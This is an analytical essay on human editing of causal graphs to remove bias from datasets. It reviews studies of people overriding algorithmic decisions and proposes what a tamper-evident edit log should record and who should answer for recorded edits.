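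Overcorrection can also escape notice because the bar chart shows absolute differences. A 4-point gap in favour of women looks the same as a 4-point gap in favour of men. To see which group is ahead, an observer has to look at D-BIAS's fourfold display, a circular diagram that gives each group's share of favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

Another displayed measure, the number of a person's nearest neighbours in the data who have a different outcome, might improve as bias grows. Doubling the edge from marital status to income makes income depend more on marital status, so similar people may get the same outcome more often. The measure would then fall, which counts as a gain in fairness, even though the gap between men and women had doubled.

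The tool also compares groups only on the attribute the editor selects. An editor who checks gender would not see how doubling the edge from marital status to income affects racial groups. The menu offers only attributes with two categories, so the editor would have to define age groups by hand to check how an experience policy affects younger candidates.

GAM Changer has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues warn that someone who watches only overall accuracy may harm an underrepresented group without noticing. Their tool shows performance figures for subgroups and requires the user to examine and confirm every edit before saving the model. These features help a careful editor find mistakes, but they don't stop a prejudiced editor from choosing a different subgroup and confirming the edits anyway.

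Both tools show their measures to the editor. Someone who receives only the edited Adult table could calculate that men and women differ by 37 points, but couldn't know that the gap was originally 19. If they also had the original table, they could compare the gaps for every group, including those the editor never checked. They still couldn't tell whether an editor who left an edge alone had overlooked it, judged it fair or wanted to keep the bias.

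## Evidence from people who override algorithmic decisions

The tests of graph and data editing, such as Ghai and Mueller's study with ten users, are too small to show how often editors leave bias in place or add to it. Researchers know more about people who override single decisions, such as a judge who sets money bail for a defendant the software rated low risk. They have studied overrides in courts, child welfare offices, and an experiment with more than a thousand professionals.

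Evidence from overrides applies only partly to data edits, because an override affects one case and an edit affects every later prediction. Many people make overrides, so harsh and lenient decisions may partly cancel out across a county, but nothing offsets a single editor's mistake. Overrides are therefore better evidence about when human judgement helps than about how much bias an editor would remove or inject.

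### Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. If the score for risk of removal is 18 or higher, a worker who decides not to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

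*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The table gives the share of children whose cases the county investigated, or would have investigated.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
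| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

These figures replace the ones in the team's original paper, which put the gap at 20 points for the tool alone and 9 points for workers using it. The county later sent the team a corrected dataset with 35,697 records instead of 51,750. The main result held, but the tool alone, which had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, was 2 points less accurate in the new data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is more accurate.

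The gap was smaller under the workers than it would have been under an automated system, but the county never used such a system, and the gap hardly changed from before the tool arrived. Relying on the tool alone would also have meant investigating more children (58% of the total), which probably explains some of its larger gap. It doesn't explain all of it, because investigating only the 26% of children with the highest scores would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points. The workers seem to have kept the tool from making the county's decisions more unequal, but not to have made them fairer.

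A software fault provided a second test. For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the correct scores. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one shown, but only about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated calls with understated scores led the county to open a case, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

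Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. When the tool flagged a call as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, they investigated it 66% of the time overall and 57% of the time when the flag was a mistake.

The workers may not have noticed the fault. They could hear the call and open the county's records, which still held the correct information, so they may have given the score limited weight. Introducing the tool had little effect on racial disparity in this study. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

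*Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in another child protection agency, where giving workers a risk score narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. The score may have corrected the workers' judgments by prompting them to compare a Black child with other low-risk children rather than with a stereotype. These workers told the researchers that they wanted greater equality, so the result may not hold where staff have other attitudes.

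### People who added disparity to a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to do part of a judge's job. Each person read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A control group saw only the profiles, while a treatment group also saw a risk model's prediction. The researchers knew what the defendants had gone on to do, so they could pay participants for accuracy.

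They measured the model's influence on estimates about each defendant as

I = (t − c) / (r − c),

where c is the control group's average estimate, t the treatment group's, and r the model's prediction. If the control group estimates 30%, the model predicts 50% and the treatment group estimates 42%, the influence is 12/20 = 0.6. A value of 0 means that people ignored the model, and 1 that they adopted its prediction.

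When the model predicted a lower risk than the control group had, its influence on participants was about the same for Black and white defendants. When it predicted a higher risk, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, a relative difference of 25.9%. Participants also raised the model's prediction in 30% of cases with a Black defendant and 22% of cases with a white defendant.

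The relative differences make the effect sound larger than it was. Where the model predicted a higher risk, seeing its prediction raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant when Green and Chen averaged the estimates by defendant, but it was when they analysed each estimate separately.

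Some of the disparity came from features other than race. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more prior arrests and convictions, and Black defendants were more often in this group. The model's estimates already reflected these records, so participants counted them twice. An editor could make the same mistake by strengthening the edge from prior offences to predicted reoffending because a long record seems obviously relevant.

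Participants who had the model did better than those who didn't, but worse than the model alone. Those with the model predicted at least a 50% chance of misconduct for 14.8% of defendants who behaved well, compared with 17.7% for the control group and 10.1% for the model. All participants were lay people in an online task, so judges might behave differently.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges already saw whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. That month, the state began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation applied to about 90% of cases, and judges had previously granted such release in far fewer of them. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words on the phone.

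*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used high-risk cases, which got no recommendation, as a comparison group. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this increase may have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until a new law required them to consider it. Allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase to the recommendation itself in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

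The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant. Albright argues that it changed decisions because judges had less to lose from a mistake when they followed it. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it.

In slides on the study, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an earlier version of the study also found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. Green and Chen describe a separate analysis that found no effect of the reform on racial disparities, so the reform's overall effect on disparities is less certain than the unequal overrides.

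### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment on hiring and lending, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

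One group decided alone. A second received advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third received advice from a "fair" AI that excluded those two variables but still used income and education, which may act as proxies for them.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, even though the researchers had warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without advice, they had favoured women slightly. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

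The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices equally in all three groups, so they passed on some of the AI's discrimination and kept their own as well. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

### Explaining a model's unfairness

A more specific warning might work better than a general one. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 lay people in the United States who decided whether to grant parole. They took criminal histories from the COMPAS data and copied each one across both races and both sexes, so that differences in treatment could not come from differences in records.

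Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart gave a size and direction for the bias and each variable's contribution to it. The researchers simulated both aids. Half of the recommendations were wrong and the charts contained random numbers, so neither helped participants decide a case.

Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between each participant's parole refusal rates for two groups. The average difference fell at each step, and they conclude that the charts made people's decisions significantly fairer than those made alone. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

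However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and the average absolute gap shrinks as the number of decisions grows. If someone with no prejudice tossed a coin to decide on four Black and four white candidates, the two refusal rates would differ by 27 points on average through luck. The last column of the table gives this figure for each condition.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap from coin tosses |
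|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

The reported gaps are so close to the coin-toss figures that chance could explain most or all of the decline. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the study that having unequal numbers of decisions in each condition would not matter, but the results suggest otherwise. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers would settle the question. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence that explaining a model's unfairness makes people fairer.

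Participants rated the system less usable with the charts (65 out of 100) than with recommendations alone (73). They correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60%. They agreed with the AI slightly less often when they saw a chart, but the difference was not significant.

### Automation bias and inaction

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions more than is justified, and notes that the EU's AI Act mentions it by name. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary treatment. It can also lead to errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Pilots, for example, may stop looking for problems that their instruments have not flagged.

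Time pressure and complex tasks worsen automation bias, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. People who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and long reliance on automation can erode the skills they need to catch its mistakes.

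People in the override studies did not give in completely to automation bias. The Allegheny workers dismissed a third of the calls that they could dismiss only with a supervisor's approval, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe their professionals as averse to the AI's advice. But everyone in these studies had to decide every case, whereas someone editing a causal graph can ignore an edge, which then stays in the graph.

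D-BIAS also shows editors a draft graph before they have drawn their own. An editor who trusts the draft may never look for a path that the discovery algorithm missed, and may accept an edge that points the wrong way because the fit score improved. Automation bias could therefore leave unfair influences in a dataset even if the editor isn't prejudiced. As a simple precaution, editors could write down the paths they expect before they see the draft.

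### Which conditions an editor shares

The better and worse results differ most clearly in what people knew that the system did not. Allegheny's workers had the call itself and the original records, and they had learned to make decisions before the score existed. Green and Chen's participants saw the model's five variables plus the defendant's race and gender. In the European experiment, the only extra information that users of the fair AI had was gender and nationality. People in both experiments had little basis for improving on the system, and their extra information invited discrimination.

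An editor can bring outside knowledge to a causal graph, such as why a hospital treated asthmatic patients sooner or whether a job needs a particular degree. But not every editor has this knowledge, and the people who tried D-BIAS were not experts in hiring or lending. Editors also don't see the individual files that might contradict the graph.

People also need to be able to recognise errors. Allegheny's workers could check a score against the records. Green and Chen's participants could not tell how accurate or fair the model was on the cases they saw, and the more confident ones performed worse. An editor's ability to recognise errors falls between these two, because the gap that D-BIAS displays can expose a crude mistake but often not a wrongly directed edge.

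Feedback is even scarcer. In interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Bail judges hear about released defendants who commit crimes but cannot learn how detained ones would have behaved. An editor gets immediate feedback on the generated table but none on what happens to people assessed using later models, unless the organisation tracks those outcomes and reports back.

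Incentives may discourage an editor from changing the draft graph. If Albright is right about judges, an editor can share the blame with the algorithm by accepting the graph, but takes responsibility for deleting an edge. The interviewed professionals also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and an editor employed by the company may do the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias. Accountability could have that effect on an editor only if other people could see which edges the editor left unchanged as well as which ones were changed.

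## What an edit log must record

To guard against a biased editor, Ghai and Mueller propose choosing the user carefully, then checking the system logs and holding that person responsible for their "action/inaction". Vejsbjerg, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Human-Centric Bias Mitigation*, demonstrate an IBM system in which users compare several correction algorithms. They also note that an organisation can log the users' choices for later scrutiny, but don't specify what the log should contain. Ghai and Mueller's tool, D-BIAS, keeps a log, but it covers only some of the editor's actions and none of their inaction.

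### The Logs view in D-BIAS

Clicking the "Logs" button in D-BIAS hides every edge of the causal graph except those that the editor added, deleted, weakened or strengthened in the debiasing stage. Deleted edges appear as dotted lines, and the variables that the tool had to simulate turn grey. After the full correction of the Adult data, the view shows three deleted edges.

Ghai and Mueller use the view to check their own changes before they evaluate the new dataset. It suits that purpose but would help a later reviewer much less. They describe no field for who made a change, when or why. The view also seems to show only the changes still in force, so it would omit settings the editor tried and abandoned. Ghai and Mueller mention a button for downloading the corrected dataset, but none for downloading the log.

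The Logs view omits changes made while refining the graph, although some of them matter more than the later edits. Reversing the edge between marital status and gender created two of the four paths from gender to income in the Adult data. Deleting the edge between age and race may have preserved much of the gap in the COMPAS data. An editor who wanted to protect a bias could delete an inconvenient edge while refining the graph, and the Logs view would look the same as if the PC algorithm had never found that edge.

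### Edges that the editor leaves alone

A list of changes omits unchanged edges. Suppose an editor of the hiring data deletes only the edge from gender to job and stops at a gap of 6 points. The Logs view then shows one dotted line and hides every untouched edge, including the one from gender to major, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the editor considered that edge.

The log should record every path the tool showed the editor, along with the editor's decision and reason, even when the decision is to keep the path. D-BIAS can already list the paths with its "Find Paths" button. It would need to save that list and block export of the corrected dataset until each path had a decision.

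The list could become long. If every pair of variables in a graph has an edge, n variables give n(n − 1)/2 edges but 2ⁿ⁻² directed paths from the first variable to the last. The nine columns of the hiring data would have at most 36 edges and 128 such paths, and fifteen columns at most 105 edges and 8,192 paths. Graphs of real data are usually far sparser, and D-BIAS found only four paths from gender to income in the Adult data. With a dense graph, the editor could decide edge by edge and add a note wherever an edge is fair on one path and unfair on another.

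The list should also cover every sensitive attribute in the dataset. Ghai and Mueller built racial bias into the hiring data as well, but they corrected only gender bias in their demonstration. A later user of the dataset would learn of that gap from an entry reading "race: not examined".

Epidemiologists have a procedure that applies the same idea to the causal graph. In *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019) start from published studies and connect every pair of variables, because omitting an edge asserts that there is no effect at all, which is a stronger claim than including one. A reviewer then examines each edge in both directions, asking whether the cause comes first, whether the effect is plausible and whether any theory supports it. The last step is a thought experiment about whether the outcome would differ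 if everyone had one value of the cause instead of another.

The reviewer keeps, reverses or deletes an edge, or marks it as running both ways, and records the decision in a log that accompanies the finished graph. The reviewer can also note low confidence in an edge. Under this procedure, a reviewer who deleted the edge between age and race from the COMPAS graph would have had to record the deletion and give a reason.

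Ferguson and colleagues accept that these judgements are subjective, and offer transparency "in lieu of objectivity". A second reader can expose some of this subjectivity. In *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research*, which follows the procedure, two reviewers extracted the edges independently.

Researchers seldom follow the whole procedure unprompted. *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research* assessed 19 studies that used causal graphs and found that none cited the procedure. Fifteen completed at least half of the steps for judging edges and combining them, but none completed any of the steps for mapping earlier findings into a graph. An organisation that wants complete logs should probably use a tool that requires them.

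### Snapshots and reasons in GAM Changer

GAM Changer, the tool physicians used to edit risk models, keeps a fuller history than D-BIAS. Its history panel is modeled on Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Each edit produces a snapshot of the whole model with a timestamp, a unique identifier and a message. The user can reload any earlier version, and must confirm every edit before saving the model and its history.

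The tool drafts a message describing what changed, and the user can add why. The user study by Wang and colleagues shows that people can make the same edit for different reasons, which a description of the change alone wouldn't record. The study's loan model gave people with almost no debt a lower score than people with slightly more, and two data scientists raised the low scores in the same way. One wanted a simpler curve and thought that other variables, such as the number of open accounts, already captured inexperience with credit. The other didn't want the model to penalize people for having no debt.

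An automatic description would be the same for both edits. But a reviewer could test the first reason by checking whether the other variables capture inexperience, whereas the second is a value judgement that no test can settle. A third participant was uncomfortable raising the scores without first asking finance experts. A history of edits doesn't record such a doubt, because the doubt doesn't produce an edit.

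GAM Changer's panel has no separate field for the editor's name, though one participant added their own to each message because their employer's rules for code required it. According to *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an early account of the tool, users can also rewrite the messages and delete edits from the history. This makes mistakes easy to fix, but it also makes a tidy history weak evidence of what happened. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's safeguards don't guarantee that a user won't inject bias or manipulate predictions, and call for research on how to audit edits.

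### Recording doubts about the graph

The reason for an edit usually assumes that a particular causal graph is correct, so a reviewer needs to know how secure that assumption is. The Causal Cards that Zanna and colleagues propose record this for individual claims about fairness. A card has six parts:

- the decision at stake and the exact claim about fairness
- the causal graph or graphs that the analyst considered
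- assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion
- whether the claim holds under plausible alternatives
- the status of the claim, which is stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
- what the organisation does in response

The status applies to one claim at a time, because the same graph may support one path well and leave another unresolved. Zanna and colleagues filled in a card for the Adult data, using the graphs from their three discovery methods. They listed inherited wealth and unequal access to education among the omissions, neither of which the dataset records. They classed the claim as assumption-sensitive or unresolved because the three graphs disagreed about the paths to salary.

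An edit log could include a card for each disputed change in the refining stage. The card for the reversed edge between gender and marital status would note that sampling bias may explain the link. Zanna and colleagues have not yet tested whether auditors or managers would understand the cards and use them well. The cards take time and expertise to complete, so an organisation might reserve them for edges whose direction could change the decision.

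### A minimal record

The table below records three decisions about the hiring data. The editor deletes the direct edge from gender to job, keeps the edge from gender to major, and strengthens the edge from work experience to job to follow a new company policy. The percentages come from Ghai and Mueller, and the other details are invented for illustration.

| Field | Gender → job | Gender → major | Work experience → job |
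|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Delete | Keep | Strengthen |
| Slider | −100% | 0% | +50% |
| Path affected | Gender → job | Gender → major → job | Age → work experience → job |
| Reason | Past managers favoured men | The company doesn't control who studies computer science | New policy favours experience |
| Doubts | None | Does the job need this major? | May harm younger candidates |
| Proposed by | Editor | Tool's list of paths | Head of recruitment |
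| Decided by | Editor, 10:05 | Editor, 10:20 | Editor, 11:10 |
| Approved by | Reviewer | Reviewer, for six months | Not yet approved |
| Graph before and after | G1 → G2 | G2 → G2 | G2 → G3 |
| Data before and after | D0 → D1 | D1 → D1 | D1 → D2 |
| Random seed | 4821 | Not needed | 4821 |
| Women who got the job | 15% → 19% | 19% → 19% | 19% → to be measured |
| Men who got the job | 26% → 25% | 25% → 25% | 25% → to be measured |
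| Data distortion | 0% → 2% | 2% → 2% | 2% → to be measured |

The reviewer can challenge the entry in the middle column. If the job doesn't need a computer science degree, the company's lack of control over who studies the subject is a poor reason for keeping the path. The approval expires after six months, an idea taken from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which logs approvals and waivers as separate events, each with an owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. A decision to keep a path that may be unfair is much like a waiver, and an expiry date forces someone to review it again.

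Ghai and Mueller give no results for strengthening the edge from work experience, so those cells are empty. In a real record, an empty cell would be a reason to withhold approval. The record gives each group's rate instead of the absolute gap, because the absolute gap doesn't show which group is ahead. A full version would also give the rates by race and by age group, especially for the third decision.

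A saved figure describes only one version of the data. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes linking each change to a test that can be rerun on later versions. The hiring company could compare the rates for younger and older candidates whenever someone retrains the model. Mushkani developed the proposal after examining the documentation of four urban planning projects that used AI, which often left the links between residents' contributions and developers' changes implicit. If a job applicant's complaint prompted an edit, the "proposed by" field should point to the complaint.

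### Rebuilding the corrected dataset

A reviewer may want to confirm that the corrected dataset came from the recorded edits. D-BIAS applies all the current edits to the original data each time, so rebuilding D2 requires D0, the graph G3 with its slider settings, and the random seed. The record must identify D0 exactly. For example, "the Adult data" would not be enough, because Ghai and Mueller used a random sample of 3,000 rows. The record can identify the file with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code.

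The seed matters because Equation 2 adds random draws whenever the editor deletes, weakens or strengthens an edge. The seed is the number from which a computer generates these draws, and the same seed and software produce the same draws. Ghai and Mueller don't mention a seed. Without the seed, a reviewer who repeated the edits would get similar averages but different values for individual candidates, and could not tell whether someone had altered a few rows by hand after the simulation.

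An editor could also rerun the simulation until chance produced a flattering result. The hiring data include 1,588 women and 2,412 men, and about 22% of all candidates got the job. If each result were an independent random draw, the gap would vary between runs with a standard deviation of

√(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/1588 + 1/2412)) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. The true variation should be smaller, since much of the data stays fixed, but the gap left after the full correction was only 1.7 points. The tool should therefore set the seed before editing begins, or the log should include every run that the editor evaluated.

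The log should also record software versions. D-BIAS uses separate R packages for the PC algorithm and its independence tests, and an update to either could change the draft graph.

### Detecting changes to the log

After a complaint, an editor or an employer may be tempted to rewrite the record. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry stores a hash calculated from its own contents and from the hash of the entry before it:

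hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which makes it impractical to find a different entry with the same hash. A much weaker rule is enough to show how the chain works. Each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the edge's new strength as a percentage of the original, and dividing by 997. The first entry uses 1 as the previous hash. The last column shows what the correct hashes would be if someone later changed the second entry from 100 to 50, to make it look as if the editor had halved the strength of the edge from gender to major.

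| Entry | Strength | Stored hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete gender → job | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Keep gender → major | 100 | 64 | 14 |
| Strengthen work experience → job | 150 | 140 | 584 |

A reviewer who recalculates the second hash gets 14 and finds 64 in the log. If the forger replaces the 64 with 14, the third hash no longer matches, because it depends on the second. The forger would have to recalculate every hash from the altered entry onwards.

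*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a working hash chain for logs of data transformations. Across 2,000 trials, a program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries at random, and verification detected every change, as the design implies. Recording each entry took about 22 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave the chain out.

The chain does not protect against someone who controls the whole log. In the example, a forger who also replaced 140 with 584 would leave a consistent chain, and so would one who removed the last entry. An outsider needs an independent copy of the latest hash to catch either change. Nakrani suggests publishing the hash through a timestamping service, though it would be simpler for the reviewer to keep a copy. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding a cryptographic signature for each person who writes to the log, which would make it harder to add an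 entry in someone else's name.

A hash chain also can't prove that an entry was true when the editor wrote it. If an editor keeps a path in order to favour men but gives business need as the reason, the chain will preserve the false reason. Nor can it reveal a decision that was never logged, so it can't replace a rule that every path must have an entry.

### Suggestions from AI

The "proposed by" field becomes more important when a language model suggests edges or corrections. *Who Asked for This? (2026)*, a paper on AI writing assistants, cites evidence that people misremember whether ideas came from them or from the AI, especially when both contributed. The tool therefore has to record the source of each edit when it is proposed.

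An edit log needs a separate entry for each step that shapes an edge, because a single label of "human" or "AI" is often too crude. For example, the PC algorithm might link age with work experience, a language model might suggest the direction, and the editor might accept the suggestion but later weaken the edge.

*ProofDiff (2026)* describes a tool with a similar history for graphs of mathematical proofs. Reviewers see a summary of each proposed change before they approve it, and for some types of document every approved edit creates a permanent revision. The history separates automatic output from human changes, although users can't yet browse it. When a reviewer matches parts of two proofs by hand, the tool gives the match a default confidence of 1.0, which is not a calibrated probability. The same default in an edit log could make an editor's guess look more certain than an algorithm's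 estimate.

*The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines software that companies use to show they comply with cybersecurity rules. It recommends logging each use of AI with the user's identity, the standing instructions given to the model and a hash of its output. For causal graphs, the log should also keep the output itself, because a hash can confirm that a text is unchanged but can't recreate it, and the model may give a different answer next time.

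The log must also record the suggestions that the editor rejected. If a language model proposed an edge from gender to job and the editor dismissed it, a list of accepted suggestions would omit that rejection, which is what a reviewer most needs to know about.

Kekatos and colleagues also show how a detailed log can exaggerate the amount of human review. In the software they examined, one answer automatically fills in related questions, and they estimate that a single answer could support about ten claims of compliance. The log has a separate entry for each claim, even though the person made only one decision. A "keep all remaining paths" button in D-BIAS would likewise produce a full set of entries from one click.

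Requiring editors to confirm each path separately would help, though an editor in a hurry can still click through the confirmations. Kekatos and colleagues treat a very short response time combined with a favourable answer as a sign of rubber-stamping, but they have not yet tested this on real users. Such a pattern could only be a reason to ask questions, because clicks and time on screen need not reflect how well someone understood the graph.

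### The privacy cost

A log this detailed records a person's judgements about race and gender, along with their name, the time and perhaps how long they hesitated. Ojewale and colleagues warn that such records should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and Kekatos and colleagues would publish response times only in aggregate. Surveillance could also make the log less informative, because an editor who expects a manager or an opposing lawyer to read every entry has a reason to leave the "doubts" field empty.

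An organisation could reduce this risk by recording editors under pseudonyms and storing the list of names separately, for use in investigating complaints. Ojewale and colleagues also recommend minimising personal content and making access to the log auditable. Auditable access would let editors find out who had read their decisions.

The people in the dataset have a privacy interest too. Nakrani's system can store the hash of a confidential file instead of a copy, which keeps applicants' details out of the log. But a reviewer who wants to rerun the edits still needs the original file, including everyone's race and gender. Deleting the file would protect the applicants, but the reviewer could then only read the editor's reasons, not verify the corrected dataset. A reasonable compromise is to keep the file under restricted access for as long as people can challenge decisions based on it, and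 to keep the log longer.

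## Who answers for a recorded edit

Even a complete and tamper-evident log is not enough to hold an editor accountable. Ghai and Mueller propose checking the logs and holding the editor responsible, which assumes that someone reads the log, that some standard shows what was wrong, that the editor can explain the decision, and that a consequence follows.

### From a log entry to a consequence

In the entry on the hiring data, for example, the editor keeps the edge from gender to major on the grounds that the company doesn't control who studies computer science. A reviewer approves this decision for six months. The company then trains a model on the dataset, and a woman with a degree in another subject complains when the model rejects her.

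Perhaps nobody has read the entry since the reviewer approved it. The applicant doesn't know the log exists, and the approval may have expired without anyone noticing. Whoever handles her complaint will probably look up the score the model gave her and may not know that a colleague edited the training data.

If a manager does open the log, they see a path left in place and a remaining gap of 6 points. Ghai and Mueller's guidance treats only a direct path as always unfair, so the editor broke no rule. The company needed to set its own rule beforehand, for example that an indirect path may stay only if the job requires the variable in the middle. The law may not supply such a rule. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the EU's AI Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable.

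The manager then asks the editor whether the job needs a computer science degree. The editor may have left the company or forgotten the case. An editor who kept the path only because a deadline was close could also come up with a better reason later. A reason recorded at the time of the edit makes that harder, but it doesn't establish whether the job needs the degree.

Suppose the editor admits that the job never needed the degree. The company might still do nothing, because retraining costs money, or it might reprimand the editor and keep using the model. Neither would help the applicant. To correct the mistake, the company would have to delete the edge from major to job, retrain the model and reconsider the people it rejected.

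All four steps have to work. If each worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of faulty edits (0.8⁴) would lead to any consequence.

### Blame for the person nearest the tool

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

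One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water, and they received much of the blame for the accident.

An edit log could shift blame to the editor in the same way. Under the published D-BIAS formula, an editor who weakens an edge by 5% can nearly double the correlation they meant to reduce. The log would show the editor's name, the edit and a wider gap, but not that the formula leaves out part of the variation in the data or that the employer had allowed an hour for the whole graph.

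Green, who co-wrote the risk-score experiment with Chen, makes a related objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, he says, and agencies and vendors can avoid answering for a faulty algorithm because a person was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and put both before the public for approval. An employer held to that standard would struggle to justify relying on an editor, since nobody has yet shown that people using D-BIAS remove bias better than software does.

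The case for naming the editor rests on how much the editor controls. The operators at Three Mile Island were misled by a light, whereas someone who doubles the strength of the edge from gender to job knows what they are doing and isn't taking the blame for anyone else. If only the organisation answers for the dataset, that person has little to lose.

Recording names can also protect an editor. The entry for the edge from "work experience" to "job" names the head of recruitment as the source of the policy, and without that name the edit would look like the editor's own idea. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* warns companies that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. It asks for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that should make them intervene, and the route for escalating a problem.

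I think both arguments imply that blame should follow control, and control over an edit is rarely all in one place.

| Party | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Tool maker | The formula, the default settings, what the display and the log include | Edits whose effect differs from their label; decisions the tool fails to record |
| Employer | The choice of editor, the time allowed, company policy, how the model is used | Policies that add bias; missing rules; models left in use after a complaint |
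| Editor | Which edges to reverse, delete, weaken, strengthen or keep | False or missing reasons; listed paths that the editor ignored |
| Approver | Whether the dataset may be used for training | Entries approved unread; approvals that lapse without a new review |

In the applicant's case, the editor would answer for giving a reason that didn't address the job, and the approver for accepting it. The employer would answer for never deciding whether the job needed the degree. The tool maker would have little to answer for, because the tool listed the path. If a 5% weakening had widened the gap, most of the responsibility would move to the tool maker, and the editor would answer only for not checking the result.

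Each duty needs a single owner. If the editor counts on the approver to catch mistakes and the approver trusts that the editor has already looked, neither may examine the edge.

### Whether expecting review changes behaviour

A log might also help before anything goes wrong, if editors take more care because they expect someone to read it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed research on people who expected to justify their judgements to others, and found that accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes increased it.

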